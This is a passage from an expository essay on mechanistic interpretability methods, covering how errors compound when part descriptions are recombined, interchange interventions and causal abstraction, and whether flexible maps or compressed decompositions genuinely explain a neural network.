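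A third view is that the evidence doesn't settle what the parts are, so researchers need explicit rules for inferring mechanisms from observations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of part as a hypothesis. Their best argument is that researchers tend to assume a network is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results. For instance, an autoencoder always returns a list of directions, so getting that list can't confirm that directions were the right parts to look for.

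Their rules require researchers to ask how far a result depends on the way they measured it, whether the network uses the information they found, what each part does with it, how the parts affect one another, and what stays the same under other conditions. They illustrate the question of how parts affect one another with an experiment on mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both halves, it did not recover in time. This suggested two partly redundant modules that can restore each other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing one half alone.

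Hu and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that individual features can change between separately trained autoencoders while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same. By the rule about what stays the same, the subspaces are better supported as parts than the features.

Rules like these can exclude some choices of parts but may leave more than one. The 20 separate features and the 100 combined ones both reconstruct the activations for every object exactly, and changing a blue square into a red one alters the activations in the same way under both descriptions. If no experiment on the network can distinguish them, we have to choose by conciseness or purpose, and justify that choice too.

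## Testing whether the described parts add up to the whole

After choosing the parts of a network and describing each one, we still have to check that the descriptions together reproduce what the network does. Accurate descriptions of the parts don't guarantee this, because small errors can grow when we combine the descriptions.

Suppose a network applies a function *f* to its input *x* and then applies *g* to the result. Our descriptions of these stages are *f̂* and *ĝ*, and their errors are at most *e_f* and *e_g*. Let *L* measure how much the second stage amplifies differences, so that two inputs to *g* that differ by 1 lead to outputs that differ by at most *L*. Then

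|*g*(*f*(*x*)) − *ĝ*(*f̂*(*x*))| ≤ *e_g* + *L* × *e_f*.

We can see why by replacing one stage at a time. Replacing *f* with *f̂* changes *g*'s input by at most *e_f*, and so changes the output by at most *L* × *e_f*. Replacing *g* with *ĝ* then changes the output by at most another *e_g*. In column multiplication, for example, *L* is 10 for the carried digit, so someone who carries 5 instead of 4 in 47 × 6 gets 292 instead of 282.

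With 20 stages that each have an error of *e* and the same *L*, the bound is *e*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*¹⁹). If *e* is 0.01, the bound is 0.2 when *L* is 1 and about 66 when *L* is 1.5. If each stage halves the differences it receives (*L* = 0.5), the bound stays below 0.02 however many stages there are.

These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel. If the 20 errors are random and independent and *L* is 1, the total will typically be about 0.045. A stage can also remove errors. If the correct value is 4, a stage that rounds to the nearest digit will correct 4.2 to 4, although it will make a 4.6 worse by turning it into 5.

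The bound also requires the error *e_g* to hold for the inputs that *f̂* supplies, which the real network may never produce. If we test *ĝ* only on the network's own activations, we don't know how it will behave after *f̂*. We therefore have to run all the descriptions together and measure the error of the whole.

### Understanding the parts without understanding the whole

Even an accurate description of a system's parts and their connections may not help us understand the whole system. A computer engineer can know how a transistor switches a current, how transistors make up a processor, how a compiler turns Python into instructions for that processor, and how to train a neural network in Python. She then understands every piece of a trained network and how the pieces are connected, but she may have no idea how the network answers a question.

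Any plan to explain a network by having thousands of researchers each interpret one small circuit has a problem, because nobody is assigned to explain how the circuits work together. The smaller the circuits are, the more of the explanation this leaves out.

However, people do build enormous systems that they understand well enough to repair and change. One is the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code. Understanding the parts can therefore lead to understanding the whole when the parts are suitable, although the engineer example shows that this isn't automatic.

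Engineers make parts suitable by keeping the connections between them simple. A programmer can save a file without knowing how the disk stores it. Digital circuits also stop errors from growing, because each component pushes its output back towards a clear high or low voltage. Ordinary training doesn't impose such rules on a network. The reply therefore gives us hope only if we can find parts of the network whose interactions are simple enough to describe, which is close to requiring that the network be nearly decomposable.

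### Swapping internal states

We can test whether a simple algorithm describes a network by changing something inside each and checking whether both respond in the same way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) make this idea exact in *Causal Abstraction*. They treat the algorithm and the network as causal models, which consist of variables and rules for calculating each variable from others. We match each of the algorithm's variables with its own group of network variables, and specify which value of the algorithm's variable each state of the group stands for. We can ignore any network variables left over.

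The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always agree. In the first, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate its final state into the algorithm's terms. In the second, we translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm. In symbols,

*τ*(run(*N* with *i*)) = run(*A* with *ω*(*i*)),

where *N* is the network, *A* is the algorithm, *τ* translates states and *ω* translates the intervention *i*.

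The usual intervention is an interchange intervention. We run the network on one input, called the base, but replace some of its activations with those it had for another input, called the source. Take a network that adds three digits, with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source. Without any intervention, the answer for the base is 6. If we copy the activations at one location from the source, the new answer depends on what that location carries:

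| What the location carries | Value from the source | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 16 | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | none | 6 |

The two orders of addition therefore predict different answers, although they agree on every ordinary sum, but we have to choose the source carefully. Geiger and colleagues (2021) illustrated the method with (4, 5, 6), for which both orders predict 12. With (4, 5, 7), importing *b* + *c* gives 13, but so does importing *a* + *c*, since 4 + 7 plus the base's 2 is 13. With (2, 4, 7), importing *a* raises the answer by 1, *b* by 2 and *c* by 4, so every combination of digits gives a different answer.

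One swap is not enough, because the location might behave as expected for these inputs but not for others. The 1,000 possible bases and 1,000 possible sources make a million pairs. Researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Some agreement is coincidental. If the location carries *b* + *c*, the hypothesis that it carries *a* + *b* will still predict the right answer for 6.7 per cent of the pairs. When the only possible answers are yes and no, an accuracy of 50 per cent may be coincidental too.

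Interchange interventions can also refute a description that sounds right and predicts every output. *Causal Abstraction* describes a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, *x* and *y*. One unit holds *x* − *y* and a second holds *y* − *x*, with negative values replaced by zero. A third holds *x* + *y*. The output is half the total of the three units, so 7 and 4 give (3 + 0 + 11) / 2 = 7. *Causal Abstraction* reduces the first two units to a yes-or-no variable for whether *x* is larger, and concludes that the network is an instance of a simple algorithm that checks which number is larger and then copies it.

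But suppose we keep 7 and 4 as the base and copy in the first two units' values, 0 and 7, from the source 2 and 9. These values mean that the second number is larger, so the algorithm should copy the base's second number and output 4. The network outputs (0 + 7 + 11) / 2 = 9. A better description is that the network adds the gap between the numbers to their sum and halves the result. With the copied gap of 7, this correctly predicts (11 + 7) / 2 = 9.

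The 2021 paper applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences contained several words such as "every" and "no". For example, the networks had to recognise that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A simple algorithm solves the task by comparing matching phrases and combining the results step by step. On the hardest test, a transformer reached 88 per cent accuracy and a recurrent network 46 per cent. Interchange interventions showed that the transformer partly followed the structure of the algorithm, while the recurrent network showed no sign of it. This is good evidence that some trained networks combine intermediate results roughly as we would expect.

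### When the map creates the match

When no group of units carries a variable by itself, researchers can use maps like those of Saha and colleagues. They swap some of the new coordinates between two inputs, rather than setting them to zero, and then translate the result back. One such method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

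*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a success of this method. A network received two pairs of objects and had to output "true" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't match this algorithm to groups of units, but they found a match after rotating the network's activation space.

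The map may supply structure that the network lacks. Suppose an adder looks up the total of *a*, *b* and *c* in a single table, stores it, and displays it. It also writes *a* + *b* in a register that nothing reads. We can describe its state with two numbers, the register and the total minus the register. For the base (1, 2, 3), these are 3 and 3. If we replace the first number with 9, the register's value for the source (4, 5, 7), and leave the second at 3, the stored total must become 9 + 3 = 12, so the adder displays 12.

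This result matches the prediction of the algorithm that begins with *a* + *b*, and it does so for every base and source. Yet the adder never uses the register. The swap changed the answer only because translating back into the original variables also overwrote the stored total. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a logical circuit with the same property.

The map in this example is linear, so requiring linear maps doesn't always prevent false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a variable in the algorithm. More flexible maps increase the risk, and in one test such a map let the gender of a subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. A false match doesn't show that the variable is absent, because the network may represent it differently.

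### Matching any algorithm to any network

With no limit on the map, the problem becomes much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some map will match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
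3. For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order of layers, to fit the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network gives the right answers.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third may fail for some language models in theory, but seems to hold in practice.

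Roughly, the result holds because no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. A complicated enough map can therefore use the activations as labels in a lookup table and make every swap produce activations that lead to the required answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that this resembles the proofs that we can make any language compositional by changing its meanings.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a program could learn such maps in practice. They first used small networks that almost perfectly performed the task with two pairs of objects. With rotations, the match to the obvious algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the earlier layers do the comparing. With a flexible nonlinear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparing happens. The most flexible map achieved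 a match of over 80 per cent even in networks with random weights.

The next experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. The models had to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose a name. Of the models discussed, only the two larger ones, with 160 and 410 million weights, learned the task. But nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, including the sizes that did not learn the task when trained.

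An untrained model has no method for choosing between Juana and Kristi. But it still passes on information about the text, and the map can learn to use that information to choose. We therefore learn little about the model from a high score with such a map.

However, the learned maps had low accuracy when the researchers trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. They conclude that researchers should check whether a map generalises, and describe the perfect map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. But testing a map on new examples may not be enough, because the maps for untrained models also worked on new examples with familiar names. The test examples have to differ from the training examples in a way that a memorised rule can't handle.

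Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept that a network implements every algorithm we can match to it in this way, since each match lets us control the network's output. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network well. We usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training, and a contrived match can't support such predictions. By contrast, if a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the obvious algorithm, we expect her to cope with pairs of arrows too.

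They cite evidence that matches found with linear maps can help predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency. They also emphasise that Sutter and colleagues found the necessary maps strikingly hard to learn, but this was true of only one of the three algorithms tried on the pairs of objects. The maps for the other two were nearly perfect, so the difficulty is less reassuring than it sounds.

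A less accurate algorithm may sometimes be the better explanation. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except for two objects that it wrongly treats as the same. Adding an exception to the algorithm would make it match the network perfectly. But the simpler algorithm lets us say that the network misrepresents those two objects, which helps explain its mistake.

An untrained network is a useful control for all these claims. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the most flexible map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training, so its score doesn't show when the model learned anything. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance. This favours the linear map, although Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that preference formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part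 of the task.

### From a wiring diagram to an explanation

Causal abstraction tests an algorithm that someone has already proposed. Gauderis and colleagues instead ask how to divide a network into parts that can be explained separately and then recombined. They start with something like a wiring diagram, made of boxes connected by wires. The diagram is the model's syntax, and the functions the boxes compute are its semantics.

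We can describe a box by its place in the diagram or by the function it computes. A compositional interpretation requires the two descriptions to agree. In the adder that begins with *a* + *b*, we might label the first box "adds the first two digits", then check this label against the 100 entries in the box's table. If someone replaces the table with one for multiplication, the label becomes false even though the wiring is the same. If we describe only the behaviour of the whole device, all three adders get the same description, "adds three digits".

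Gauderis and colleagues write this requirement as

*I_S* = *I_C* ∘ ⟦·⟧.

Here ⟦·⟧ maps each box to the function it computes, *I_C* maps functions to human descriptions, and *I_S* maps boxes directly to descriptions. The symbol ∘ means that we apply ⟦·⟧ first and then *I_C*. Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes, because both routes from a box give the same description.

Agreement alone is a weak requirement, since "computes a mathematical function" is a correct description of every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add compositional faithfulness, which requires the description of each part to be detailed enough for us to reconstruct its function. If *f* is a part and *f*\* is the function we reconstruct from its description, then

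*d*(⟦*f*⟧, *f*\*) ≤ *ε*

for every part. The distance *d* measures how far apart the two functions are on the inputs we care about, and *ε* is the error we are willing to accept. We can include inputs produced by interventions if we want the explanation to be correct about causes.

According to Gauderis and colleagues, reconstructing every part necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true when *ε* is zero, but otherwise the errors can grow, and the paper gives no bound for the recombined whole. A tolerance of 0.01 for each part would allow the total error of about 66 that we calculated for 20 stages, so the whole still needs to be checked directly.

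Their comparison of existing methods shows a drawback of checking only the whole. A method that only has to preserve the whole network's behaviour can find mechanisms spread over several components, but its parts may not correspond to anything in the original network. A transcoder has to imitate one component, so we can measure its error for that component, but it can't capture a mechanism spread over several.

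### Choosing the shorter explanation

To find the most concise of the decompositions that are faithful enough, Gauderis and colleagues count three costs:

*L*(total) = *L*(diagram) + Σ *L*(function of each part) + *L*(interpretation).

The first two costs depend only on the model. The third is the cost of connecting the functions to concepts a person already has. A refinement divides the model into different parts without changing what the model computes. It is compressive if it doesn't increase the first two costs combined.

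Their example is a linear model that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 numbers. They charge 16 bits for each box or wire and 8 bits for each weight:

| Decomposition | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate parts for animal and colour, with a link between them | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same parts without the link | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

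The last step is valid only if the part for colour did not use the link. In that case, removing the link saves 80 bits and shows that the two judgements are independent.

We can shorten the description further by merging the two consecutive boxes that identify the animal in the last decomposition. They have 128 and 8 weights, and because both are linear, a single box with 64 weights can replace them. The model then has seven boxes and wires and 128 weights, and its description takes 1,136 bits. But merging the boxes removes an intermediate result that the original model calculates. The new description is therefore not a refinement in the strict sense, which requires a counterpart for every original part. The looser version that Gauderis and colleagues allow in practice requires only that the behaviour of the whole stay the same, so the shortest description may leave out a step that the network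 takes.

A shorter description of the model can also be offset by parts that take more bits to interpret. Under the parsimony criterion, a compressive refinement improves the explanation if it saves at least as many bits in describing the model as it adds in interpreting the parts. Removing the link in the example is therefore worthwhile if the new parts take no more than 80 extra bits to explain.

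Nobody knows how to count those extra bits objectively. A description that uses sines and cosines may be short for someone who knows trigonometry and very long for someone who doesn't. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the count depends on the interpreter and concentrate on the quantities they can measure.

### Is a compressed model easier to understand?

Gauderis and colleagues use the weak principle of explanatory optimism, a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, to connect the measurable costs with human understanding. (Ayonrinde is also one of Gauderis's co-authors.) The conjecture is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system if its success depends on implicit knowledge of explanations and these explanations are not too complex.

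It is somewhat plausible, because a network and a person who learn the same task encounter the same regularities, and distinguishing animals from colours may help both. Gauderis and colleagues also cite work in which compression tended to produce parts that people could interpret.

But compression doesn't generally make things clearer. A compressed text file is shorter than the original but impossible to read. A network might also rely on regularities for which we have no concepts, and then even its simplest parts would be hard to explain. The conjecture is also hard to test, because it doesn't specify which behaviour is important or how complex an explanation may be.

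Gauderis and colleagues suggest building the optimism into the way we count bits, by giving shorter codes to the kinds of parts we expect people to understand, such as those with few connections. If the code ranks models in the same order as the difficulty of interpreting them, every compressive refinement satisfies the parsimony criterion by definition, whether or not the conjecture is true. But we can't tell whether a code has this property without knowing how hard different models are to interpret, which is what we couldn't measure.

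The paper is theoretical, and its only numerical example is the small model of animals and colours. Researchers could test the proposal by giving different people equally faithful decompositions of one trained network that vary in length, and asking them to predict what the network will do after an intervention. If explanatory optimism is right and the code is well chosen, people with shorter decompositions should usually predict better.

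### What a good test reports

Researchers testing a decomposition should first report which inputs the test covers. A map that works for new sentences about Juana and Kristi may fail when the names change. The test should also cover states produced by interventions, because two descriptions that predict the same normal behaviour may make different predictions about these states.

Researchers should also measure the error of each part's description, both on the network's own activations and on the slightly wrong inputs that the other descriptions supply. It helps to report how strongly later stages amplify an error, since an error that is harmless in the last stage may be serious in the first.

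Researchers need to measure the error of the recombined whole separately, with every description in place at once. If 20 descriptions are each correct for 99 per cent of the inputs they receive, the combined description could still be wrong for up to 20 per cent of inputs. Anyone claiming that the parts add up to the whole also has to say which parts are included, because the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed predicted text better with all its subcomponents than with only the important ones.

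Finally, a test should compare the decomposition with a rival tested under the same conditions, including an equally flexible map and as much training. Suppose one hypothesis, that a network first adds *a* and *b*, correctly predicts 98 per cent of swaps. If a rival hypothesis, that it first adds *b* and *c*, predicts 97 per cent with the same kind of map, we have learned almost nothing about the order of addition. If the rival predicts only 7 per cent, about what coincidence would give, and the map also fails on an untrained network, we have good reason to think the network adds *a* and *b* first.
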